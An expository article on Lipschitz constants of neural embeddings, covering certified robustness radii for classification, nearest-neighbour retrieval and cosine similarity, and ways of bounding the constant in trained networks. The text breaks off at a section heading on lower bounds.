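# Lipschitz constants of neural embeddings: what they say about adversarial robustness, and what constraining them costs in accuracy

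## Embeddings, small perturbations and the Lipschitz constant

A neural embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained neural network computes for an input such as a photograph or a sentence. The word also refers to the function that computes it. The Lipschitz constant of that function, written L, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a mathematician at Bonn who first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Machine-learning researchers took it up about 150 years later, after finding that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could move its vector a long way and so change what a program concluded from it. If L is small, a small change to the input cannot move the vector far. But a network that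 barely reacts to small changes may also miss small differences that matter, so limiting L can reduce accuracy.

### What embeddings are for

Training arranges the vectors so that distance reflects similarity. Two photographs of the same chair should lie close together and far from a photograph of a lamp. Wayfair, an online seller of home goods, uses this for image search. *From Pixels to Purchase* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company computed embeddings for over 200 million catalogue images in advance and indexed them. When a customer uploads a photograph of a living room, one network draws boxes around the objects that might be for sale, and another turns the contents of each box into a vector. The search software then fetches the catalogue images with the nearest vectors. For a chair, these are mostly other chairs, so the object doesn't have to be labelled first.

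Embedding vectors usually contain far fewer numbers than the images they represent. The marketplace system in *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, stores 128 numbers for each product photo.

Classification uses the same vectors. Usually, a last layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix to get one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. CLIP, a widely used pair of networks, doesn't have that layer. One network embeds images and the other embeds text, and training moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption. To classify a picture, a programmer writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for every class, embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's embedding.

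"Closest" here means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the dot product of the vectors after each is divided by its length, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If u and v both have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), which *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses to turn CLIP's similarity score into a distance. Ranking by cosine similarity therefore gives the same order as ranking by the distance between normalised vectors, and a limit on how far a normalised vector can move also limits how much its cosine similarities can change.

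### Small changes chosen by an adversary

A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, and a norm measures its size. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, max |δᵢ|. Norms below are l2 unless stated otherwise.

Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which programs rescale to run from 0 to 1. An adversary with an l-infinity budget of 1/255 can therefore change every colour value by one level, which nobody would see. The l2 length of that change depends on the size of the image. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. Changing them all by one level gives an l2 length of √3072/255, about 0.22. In an image of 322 by 322 pixels, the same one-level change has an l2 length of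 2.19. Comparing budgets in the two norms therefore requires a conversion that accounts for image size.

Ordinary networks lose almost all their accuracy under attacks with budgets of this order. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network that classified 92.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.28% under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, with an l2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image, that budget allows a change of little more than two levels per colour value.

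Search by embedding is no more robust. In visual place recognition, a robot or car works out where it is by finding the most similar picture in a database of photographs with known positions. The usual score is Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest database image shows the right place. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked two published models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, which score 92.3% and 93.7% on the Pitts30k benchmark. Their simulated attacker knows the network's weights and the database vectors but can alter only the query. In 20 small steps, it pushes the query's vector away from the nearest correct match and towards the nearest wrong ones. With a budget of 1/255, Recall@1 dropped to 0.0% for SuperVLAD on all four benchmarks and to at most 0.2% for BoQ.

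Similarity judgements fail in the same way. Croce's group used a test in which people choose which of two images is more similar to a third. One CLIP model matched the human choice 81.7% of the time on the original images, but 0.0% of the time after the attack changed the third image by up to 4/255 per colour value.

Adversarial perturbations are worst cases. Brau and colleagues point out that they are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still fail completely against an attacker who knows which direction to perturb the input. The Lipschitz constant suits this problem better than an average would because it is also a worst-case quantity.

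### Measuring the stretch

Let f be the function from inputs to vectors. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. Put another way, take the ratio of output distance to input distance for every possible pair, and L is the ceiling on those ratios. Where f is smooth and returns a single number, L equals the length of its steepest gradient, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). If nobody can find a finite ceiling because none exists, f is not Lipschitz at all.

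For example, the matrix diag(3, 0.5) has Lipschitz constant L = 3. It triples the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, so a perturbation (a, b) becomes (3a, 0.5b). The new length, √(9a² + 0.25b²), is at most 3√(a² + b²), three times the original length. The perturbation (1, 0) reaches this limit, since it becomes (3, 0). A perturbation along the second coordinate shrinks to half its size, and one at 45 degrees grows by a factor of about 2.15, so an adversary who knows the matrix will perturb only the first coordinate.

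The greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. The b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W.

Unlike a matrix, most functions stretch distances by different factors in different places. For these functions, it helps to distinguish the global Lipschitz constant, which covers all pairs of inputs, from the local constant, which covers only pairs in a neighbourhood of one input. The two can differ greatly, as in the normalising step behind cosine similarity, which divides each vector by its length. Close to a vector of length 10, this step shrinks distances to about a tenth or less. But two vectors of length 0.01 that point in opposite directions are 0.02 apart before the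 division and 2 apart after it, a stretch of 100. The factor grows without limit as the vectors get shorter, so the step has no finite global constant. The local constant is more informative for a particular photograph, but it has to be computed for each photograph, whereas a global constant is computed only once.

### From one layer to a whole network

A deep network is a chain of layers, each acting on the output of the one before. Suppose one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2. Two inputs at distance d are then at most 3d apart after the first layer and at most 6d apart after the second. In general the constants of successive layers multiply:

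Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f).

The layers between the weight matrices rarely increase the bound. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a plain network, the rule therefore gives a bound equal to the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices, called the product bound.

The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. For example, applying diag(3, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 3) makes every vector exactly 1.5 times as long, but the product bound is 9. The bound is usually far too pessimistic in trained networks, too. The rule is more useful as a design principle, because if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too, however deep it is. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz.

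Researchers applied the product rule to this problem almost as soon as they noticed it. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that deliberate changes to the input could fool neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier). Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, and coined the term "adversarial example" in a paper published in 2014. They observed that an image made to fool one network often fooled others with different layers or different training images. To explain the weakness, they treated the network as a sequence of layers, calculated a bound on how much each layer could stretch a change in its input, and found that the bounds were large. Bounds this large do not rule out a tiny change growing at every layer until it overwhelms the output.

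This explanation was incomplete, because a large upper bound allows for instability without proving that there is any. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) soon attributed adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour instead. For example, suppose a score is the sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Raising every value by just one level, or 1/255, raises the score by about 12. The two accounts overlap, since a linear function can also have a large Lipschitz constant. For this sum, L is √3072, or about 55.

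Few people today need the layer bounds of 2014 to explain why ordinary networks fail. The lasting contribution was the method of analyzing a network layer by layer, which later researchers used to design networks by choosing layers whose Lipschitz constants they could limit.

### Clean, certified and attacked accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network answers correctly. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share that it answers correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε, so at ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. For larger budgets, robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on every allowed perturbation. Brau and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network's answer stays correct under all of them is NP-complete, which in practice rules out exact computation for networks of any interesting size. Researchers instead compute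 upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. If L is known, such proofs take little computation. L and the margin, which is the gap in score between the right answer and its closest competitor, give a certified radius within which no perturbation changes the answer. Certified accuracy is never higher than the true robust accuracy, and it can be lower because proof methods may fail to certify an input that is in fact safe.

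Attacked accuracy is the share still answered correctly after a particular attack. Every input that falls to the attack is certainly not robust. Some of the survivors may be no better and have merely escaped because the search missed the perturbation that would have worked. So attacked accuracy is never lower than the true figure, and the three always stand in the same order:

certified ≤ true ≤ attacked.

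Better attacks lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, and better proofs raise the lower bound. The remaining gap varies widely. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 79.8%. At an l-infinity budget of 2/255, its attacked accuracy is 65.9% and its certified accuracy is 62.7%, so its robust accuracy is known to within about three points. For an ordinarily trained text classifier whose adversary may swap words for synonyms, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) could only place the robust accuracy between 0% and about 50%.

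Certified accuracy is guaranteed to be no higher than attacked accuracy only when both are measured with the same perturbation budget and norm, and published tables do not always match them. For one network, *LiST* reports a certified accuracy of 62.12% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and a lower attacked accuracy of 51.80% at a radius of 0.5.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single perturbation within the certified radius refutes a certificate if it changes the answer, whereas one more successful attack doesn't refute an attacked accuracy of 60%, which already allows for failures. A certificate is therefore the stronger claim, but it covers only whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate can establish only that it will make the same mistake on all similar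 pictures. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified answers that are also correct.

How well L measures robustness and how much lowering it reduces accuracy are separate questions. L alone is a poor measure of robustness, because multiplying every vector an embedding produces by ten makes L ten times as large but leaves every query's nearest neighbours unchanged. L is informative only when compared with the margins, and only if the bound that can be computed is reasonably close to the true L.

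Reducing L can also reduce accuracy. In the extreme case, an embedding that sends every input to the same vector has L = 0, so no perturbation can change its output, but it is useless. Training can push a network in that direction. Several classifiers in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gave almost every document the same label, and one had a certified accuracy close to its clean accuracy of 51.9% regardless of text length. Usable networks lie between that extreme and the standard CIFAR-10 network, which has 92.95% clean accuracy and 0.28% accuracy under attack. Determining how much clean accuracy is lost for a given reduction in L takes both mathematics and experiment.

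## Proofs that a bounded constant keeps results stable

To prove that a perturbation cannot change an answer, it helps to separate the embedding from whatever a program does with its vectors. Suppose the answer stays the same as long as the vector moves by less than some distance r. An embedding with Lipschitz constant L moves the vector by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer stays the same for every perturbation with

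‖δ‖ < r/L.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, apply this rule to prototype classifiers, which store one or more representative vectors per class and assign each input to the class of the nearest vector. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", and its proof is very short. The theorem is useful because r depends only on the geometry of the vectors, which is much simpler than the network that produced them. L also has to hold only between the input and points within r/L of it, so a local constant is enough. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen merely penalise excessive stretching at randomly sampled points, which does not prove a value of L for their network, so their radii are estimates rather than certificates.

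The rest of the work is to find r for each kind of answer.

### Classification scores

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an input x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of F. The margin M is the highest score minus the second-highest. A perturbation δ changes the scores by a vector v of length at most L‖δ‖.

To change the answer, an attacker has to close the gap between the winner and some rival. The shortest v that closes a gap of M lowers the winner's score by M/2, raises the rival's by M/2 and leaves the other scores alone. Its length is √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. Lowering only the winner's score would take a v of length M, and overtaking with a class further down the list would also take a longer one. The answer therefore stays the same whenever L‖δ‖ < M/√2, which gives the certified radius

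M/(√2 L).

If the two highest scores are 5 and 3 and L = 1, the radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. If L = 10, it is 0.14.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used it to certify networks that were too large for the exact methods of the time. The √2 is specific to the l2 norm. Brau and colleagues give a version for other norms, in which the √2 becomes 2 for l-infinity because both scores can move by the full amount at once under an l-infinity limit.

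Tsuzuku's group also proved a version that treats the embedding and the last layer separately. If the score of class i is the dot product of the embedding with a weight vector wᵢ, plus a constant, then the gap between classes y and i changes by at most ‖w_y − wᵢ‖ times the distance the embedding moves. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals i, of

(F_y − Fᵢ) / (L ‖w_y − wᵢ‖),

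where L is now the constant of the embedding alone. This version benefits from the actual directions of the weight vectors. Two classes with similar weight vectors have scores that rise and fall together, so an attacker has to move the embedding a long way to change the gap between them. The formula with √2 has to allow for the worst pair of directions. If its L comes from multiplying the embedding's constant by the spectral norm of the last layer, its radius is never larger than the one from the weight differences.

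A year earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a margin certificate from local slopes. They treated the predicted class's lead over one rival class as a function of the input. Along a straight line from x to x + δ, the lead can fall by at most the steepest slope along that line times ‖δ‖. So if the lead at x is M and the slope is at most K within distance R of x, the rival cannot overtake as long as ‖δ‖ is below both M/K and R. The limit R is necessary because the bound K is only known to hold within that distance.

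R can be chosen freely. A larger R lets the proof cover a greater distance, but it can also raise the bound on the slope, which shrinks the quotient. Suppose the winner leads by 2. If the slope is at most 1 within distance 1 of the input, the quotient is 2, but the proof only guarantees a radius of 1. If the slope is at most 1.25 within distance 1.5, the quotient is 1.6 and the guaranteed radius is 1.5. If the slope rises to 4 within distance 2, the quotient and the radius both drop to 0.5. The best of these three choices is R = 1.5.

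A linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere, so this certificate equals the exact distance at which the answer changes. For other classifiers it can still be much better than a global one. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds on the slopes were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. But they derived the calculation only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers. Tsuzuku's group accepted a cruder global constant because they could compute it for a 16-layer network.

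### The nearest item in a collection

A search compares distances instead of scores. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) defines a query's margin d as its distance to the nearest item of a different class minus its distance to the nearest item of the same class. If d is positive, the search succeeds and the query counts towards Recall@1.

Suppose a perturbation moves the query's vector by a distance s. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the item that was the nearest right one grows by at most s, and the distance to every wrong item shrinks by at most s. The right item's lead therefore falls by at most 2s and remains positive as long as s < d/2. With r = d/2, the certified radius is

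d/(2L).

For example, if the nearest correct item is at distance 0.6 and the nearest wrong one is at 0.9, then d = 0.3, and the certified radius for L = 1 is 0.15. In a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers a one-level change in any 1,463 of the 3,072 colour values. For L = 10, the radius is 0.015, which covers a one-level change in only 14 values.

The guarantee covers only the class of the top result. Under a perturbation within the radius, a search for a chair still returns a chair, but possibly a different one. A shop that needs the same product to stay on top has to treat every other item as wrong. The margin is then the difference between the query's distances to the nearest and second-nearest items, which is likely to be small in a catalogue with many similar products.

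### The plane midway between two items

The radius d/(2L) covers the worst case, in which an attack moves the query directly away from the right item and directly towards the wrong one. This is possible only if the query lies on the straight line between them. Otherwise no single direction does both, and an exact calculation gives a larger radius.

Call the query's vector q, the right item's a and the wrong item's b. The points equally far from a and b form a plane midway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them (in more than three dimensions, a hyperplane). The wrong item can overtake the right one only if q reaches this plane, so r is the distance from q to the plane. To find it, expand the squared distances:

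‖q − b‖² − ‖q − a‖² = 2⟨q, a − b⟩ + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The two terms in ‖q‖² cancel, so the right-hand side is linear in q. If q moves by a vector v, it changes by 2⟨v, a − b⟩, which is never more than 2‖v‖‖a − b‖. The shortest movement that brings it to zero therefore has length

r = (‖q − b‖² − ‖q − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

If the two items in the example are 1.0 apart, r = (0.81 − 0.36)/2 = 0.225, which is 50% more than 0.15. Dividing by L gives a certified radius of 0.225 for L = 1 and 0.0225 for L = 10. A one-level change to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of 0.217, just within the radius for L = 1.

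For given distances from the query, the plane improves the radius more when the two items are closer together. With distances of 0.6 and 0.9, the separation between the items can be anything from 0.3 to 1.5. At 1.5 the query lies between the two items, and r is 0.15, equal to d/2. At 0.3 the right item lies between the query and the wrong item, and r is 0.75. The plane never gives a smaller radius than d/2, because the difference of the squared distances equals d times their sum, and that sum is at least as large as the separation. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove a more general form of this comparison. They credit the plane formula to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*. The argument for d/2 is still useful where there is no such plane, because it needs only the triangle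 inequality and so works for many measures of distance besides l2.

With many wrong items, the program has to compute r for each and take the smallest, which does not always come from the wrong item nearest the query. Suppose b is at distance 0.9 from the query and 0.5 from a, so its r is 0.45. Another wrong item could be at distance 1.0 from the query, on the opposite side from a, and 1.6 from a. Its r is (1.00 − 0.36)/3.2 = 0.2, so it sets the limit even though it is farther from the query than b.

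Having more than one right item cannot weaken the certificate. A wrong item becomes the top result only if it is closer than all the right ones, so for each wrong item the program can use whichever right item gives the largest r. Voráček and Hein show that using only the nearest right item also gives a valid certificate, with the same amount of computation as the d/2 formula.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) applies the same geometry to classes the network never saw in training. The classifier represents each new class by the average embedding of a few examples, and the certified radius is the distance to the midway plane divided by L. However, the formula printed in the paper's theorem and algorithm divides by the square of the separation, while the derivation leads to division by the separation itself. When the separation is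 less than 1, the printed formula overstates the radius. In the case above with a separation of 0.5, it gives 0.9 instead of 0.45, so an attacker could change the answer well within the printed radius.

### Cosine similarity

Many systems rank items by cosine similarity instead of distance. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, certify judgements about which of two images is more like a reference image. Their network is 1-Lipschitz, all its output vectors have length 1, and the attacker may change only the reference. They prove that the judgement stays the same within the radius

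(cos(q, a) − cos(q, b)) / ‖a − b‖.

This is the midway-plane formula in another notation. For vectors of length 1, the difference of the squared distances is twice the difference of the cosines, and this factor of 2 cancels the 2 in the denominator. In the example, distances of 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to cosines of 0.82 and 0.595, which differ by 0.225. Dividing by the separation of 1.0 gives 0.225 again.

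*LipSim* compares its result with the formula for classification scores. A perturbation can change each of the two cosines by at most ‖δ‖, so the pair, treated as two scores, has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. Tsuzuku's formula then gives a radius equal to the difference between the cosines divided by √2 · √2 = 2, which is 0.1125 in the example. The *LipSim* formula divides the same difference by the separation, which is at most 2 for vectors of length 1, so its radius is never smaller.

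Further geometry would gain little. The shortest path from q to the plane is about 0.225 long, but it leaves the sphere of unit-length vectors, where a query vector has to stay. The nearest point on the plane that a query vector can reach is about 0.226 away.

All these certificates concern the order of the items. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead provides a guarantee for the embedding itself. It averages over noisy copies of the input to guarantee a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the original and attacked embeddings.

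### Dividing by length

A network doesn't usually produce vectors of length 1, so the program divides each raw vector z by its length. This step has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope at z is 1/‖z‖, which grows without limit as z gets shorter. But if every raw vector has length at least m, the division stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/m, and the constant of the normalised embedding is at most L/m. A 1-Lipschitz network with vectors as short as 0.1 can have a constant of 10 after normalisation.

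Ghazanfari's group deal with this by adding a fixed vector to every raw embedding to lengthen it. If the result is still shorter than 1, their system abstains. It never abstained on NIGHT, the set of human similarity judgements they used for testing.

Short query vectors cause less trouble for the ranking than for the distances. Let a and b be item vectors of length 1. The query's cosine similarities to them are ⟨z, a⟩/‖z‖ and ⟨z, b⟩/‖z‖, and since both have the same divisor, the item with the larger dot product wins whatever the length of z. An attacker therefore has to bring ⟨z, a − b⟩ down to zero, which means moving the raw vector by at least

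⟨z, a − b⟩/‖a − b‖ = ‖z‖ (cos(z, a) − cos(z, b)) / ‖a − b‖.

Dividing this by the constant of the raw network gives a certified radius that requires no minimum vector length. It equals the *LipSim* radius multiplied by the length of the query's raw vector. In the example with L = 1, a raw vector of length 1 gives 0.225, one of length 0.1 gives 0.0225 and one of length 10 gives 2.25. Therefore, if the unperturbed query's raw vector has length at least 1, the order of the two items is safe within the *LipSim* radius, even if a perturbation makes the vector shorter than 1.

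The lengths of the item vectors do affect the ranking, because an item with a long vector could have the largest dot product despite pointing in a worse direction. Dividing by the lengths prevents this, and in a fixed collection the operator can do it once, in advance. If an attacker can alter the items' images, the proof needs a minimum length for their vectors.

### When an attacker can change the collection

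*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) covers two kinds of attack, one that perturbs the query and one that perturbs candidates in the collection to raise or lower their rank. Which attack is feasible depends on what the attacker can modify. On a marketplace, for example, sellers upload the photographs that customers search, so a seller could perturb the candidates.

The triangle inequality also gives a certified radius when the attacker perturbs the collection, with or without the query. Suppose the query stays fixed, but the attacker may perturb every image in the collection by up to ε. Each image's vector then moves by at most Lε, so the right image's distance from the query grows by at most Lε and each wrong image's distance shrinks by at most Lε. The right image's initial lead, d, therefore falls by at most 2Lε, and the certified radius is d/(2L), the same as for a perturbed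 query. If the attacker also perturbs the query by up to ε, each distance can change by up to 2Lε and the lead can fall by up to 4Lε, which reduces the certified radius to d/(4L).

The midway plane doesn't help when all the items can move, because the attacker can push the right item directly away from the query and pull the wrong one directly towards it, wherever the two lie. A seller who controls only one wrong item has a harder task, since that item's vector alone has to cover the whole difference in distance.

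For distances of 0.6 and 0.9, with the right and wrong items 1.0 apart, the certified radii are:

| What the attacker can perturb | Formula | L = 1 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query, by the triangle inequality | d/(2L) | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| The query, by the midway plane | r/L | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| One wrong item | d/L | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| All items | d/(2L) | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| All items and the query | d/(4L) | 0.075 | 0.0075 |

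These radii apply only if the attacker can perturb only images that are already in the collection. A seller who can add a new image may place its vector as close to the query as they like, whatever the value of L.

### Separation relative to L

In the table, a tenfold increase in L makes every radius ten times smaller, but only because the distances stay the same. In practice, changing an embedding usually changes both L and the distances. For example, halving every item and query vector halves L without making the search any more robust. L falls from 1 to 0.5, the distances fall from 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.3 and 0.45, and d falls from 0.3 to 0.15, so the radius d/(2L) is still 0.15. The radius from the midway plane, r/L, also stays at 0.225, because r falls from 0.225 to 0.1125.

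Khan and colleagues describe a similar effect in training. A tighter limit on L also pulls the embeddings together, so the radius is a ratio of two shrinking quantities, and the smallest possible L is not necessarily the best. A constant map has L = 0 but leaves no margin to certify. Tsuzuku's group found the same problem when their training method requires an extremely large certified radius, because a constant function then becomes the best solution.

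Dividing each embedding vector by its length fixes the scale. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so d is at most 2 and d/(2L) is at most 1/L. The midway plane gives the same limit, because it passes through the origin when a and b have equal length, so no unit-length query is more than 1 away from it. For a normalised embedding with L = 10, these formulas therefore can't give a certified radius above 0.1. Even L = 1 doesn't guarantee a radius of any particular size, since the vectors may all lie close together.

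The distance between the original images also limits the radius d/(2L). If two images are a distance D apart, an embedding with constant L can place their vectors at most LD apart. The margin d is never more than the distance between the vectors of the query and the nearest wrong item, so the radius is at most D/2 for those two images, however small L is.

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows that a function can reach this limit on a given set of examples if every two examples with different labels are more than c apart. The function is 1 at each positive example and falls steadily to 0 at distance c/2. Around each negative example, it rises from −1 to 0 over the same distance. Its slope is 2/c, and its sign is correct for every perturbation smaller than c/2. The L that a classifier needs depends on how far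 apart the classes are and on the range of its scores. With scores of 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, the same classifier would have ten times the L and the same robustness. The function memorises its examples, and Huster's group expect it to do poorly on new ones.

### A large constant does not prove fragility

Each certified radius is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. If L is small relative to the margin, the answer is stable. A large L weakens the certificate, but the answer may still be stable.

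This can happen because the embedding stretches distances in a direction that doesn't affect the ranking. For example, an embedding that keeps the first coordinate of its input and multiplies the second by 10 has L = 10. If a and b differ only in the first coordinate, and the query is 0.225 from the plane midway between them, the certified radius is 0.0225. But changing the second coordinate moves the query parallel to the plane, so an attacker has to change the first coordinate by 0.225, ten times the certified radius, to cross it.

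The stretching may also occur far from any real input. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes. Its global L depends only on these transitions, where there may be no data. In the two-class example, the score could stay at 1 around the positive examples and at −1 around the negative ones, and change over a narrow strip between them. If the strip has width w, the slope there is 2/w. Narrowing the strip raises L without limit, while every example is still classified correctly under the same perturbations.

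Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that if examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a neural network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant and still classify them correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. They also prove that the layers of a network can have arbitrarily large norms while the whole network has L = 0. For example, a network that multiplies a number by 1,000, applies ReLU, multiplies by −1,000 and applies ReLU again always outputs 0, although the product of its layers' constants is a million.

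Liang and Huang compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained on adversarially perturbed images. The adversarially trained classifiers withstood attacks much better, yet their layer norms were similar or larger. This is evidence against judging robustness by layer norms, but it doesn't show how L compares with the margins in those networks.

Tsuzuku's group measured how weak a certificate can be. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while a standard attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to change the answer, about 80 times as large. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer lies somewhere between the two, but the certificate alone does not show where.

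Proving that an answer is fragile requires finding a perturbation that changes it, which also gives a lower bound on L. In the example with r = 0.225, a perturbation of size 0.01 that makes the wrong item win must move the query's vector by at least 0.225, so L is at least 0.225 / 0.01 = 22.5.

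## Measurements of the constant in trained networks

Every certified radius above has L in its denominator, but nobody knows L exactly for a trained network of any useful size. For a given pattern of which ReLUs output zero and which pass their input on, the network acts as a single matrix, whose spectral norm is easy to compute. L is the largest of these norms over all the patterns that some input can produce. But a network with only 100 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing L is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it quickly for every network.

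Researchers estimate L instead. An overestimate makes the certified radius smaller than it could be but still valid, whereas with an underestimate, a perturbation within the radius may change the network's answer.

### Upper bounds

The product bound takes the least computation of any upper bound. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) explain how to compute it for common image classifiers. A convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, is a linear map, so its constant is its spectral norm. Batch normalisation multiplies each feature by its own factor, so its constant is the largest of these factors. A residual layer adds its input x to a function g(x), so its constant is at most 1 + Lip(g). For 16 residual layers in a row, each with Lip(g) = 1, the product bound is therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

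The product bound can also become looser as layers are added. Applying diag(2, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 2) returns every vector unchanged, so L is 1, but the product bound is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, L is still 1, but the bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Overestimating the constants for the other layers loosens the bound further. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, when the correct value is 1/4. In a network with five sigmoid layers, this mistake makes the bound 1,024 times too large.

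An error in the spectral norms can have the opposite effect. Software usually estimates these norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. For diag(3, 0.5) and the starting vector (1, 1), the first estimate is 2.15 and the second is 2.999. The estimates approach the true value of 3 from below because the matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early therefore understates L and inflates the certified radius. The newer Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above.

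LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, gives a tighter upper bound through semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices. It treats each neuron separately instead of summarising a whole layer by one number. Suppose a perturbation changes a ReLU's input by v and its output by h. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so h lies between 0 and v, and therefore vh − h² ≥ 0. LipSDP combines these inequalities with the network's weights to compute the bound.

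The two matrices above, with a ReLU for each coordinate between them, show how this works. Each coordinate passes through one neuron with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. These are 2 and 0.5 for the first neuron, and 0.5 and 2 for the second. If an input coordinate changes by u, the value entering the neuron changes by au, and the output changes by bh. The goal is to find the largest F for which u² ≥ F b²h² in every case, because L is then at most √(1/F). For this it is enough to find a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that

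u² − F b²h² − λ(auh − h²) ≥ 0

for all u and h, since the term in brackets is never negative. The left-hand side is a quadratic, and it stays non-negative as long as λ − a²λ²/4 ≥ F b². The best choice is λ = 2/a², which gives F = 1/(a²b²). This equals 1 for both neurons, so LipSDP bounds L by 1, its exact value.

In a real network, one large quadratic covers all the inputs and neurons, and a solver searches for the multipliers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes a variant that takes less computation and uses a single multiplier for all the neurons in each layer. In the example, the best shared multiplier is 16/17, and the bound rises to 2.125, still well below the product bound of 4.

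LipSDP is practical only for fairly small networks. It can be solved in polynomial time (*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, 2025), but its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani split the problem into a chain of small ones, one per layer, so computing time grows only linearly with depth.

Their method can also bound the local constant near a given input. If no perturbation within the chosen radius can switch a particular ReLU, its slope there is fixed at 0 or 1, which tightens the bound. In very small neighbourhoods, their bounds came close to the slope at the centre, the lowest value a valid local bound can have. The underlying theorem applies to any run of consecutive layers, so it can bound an embedding without the classification layer after it.

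### Lower bounds from sampled inputs

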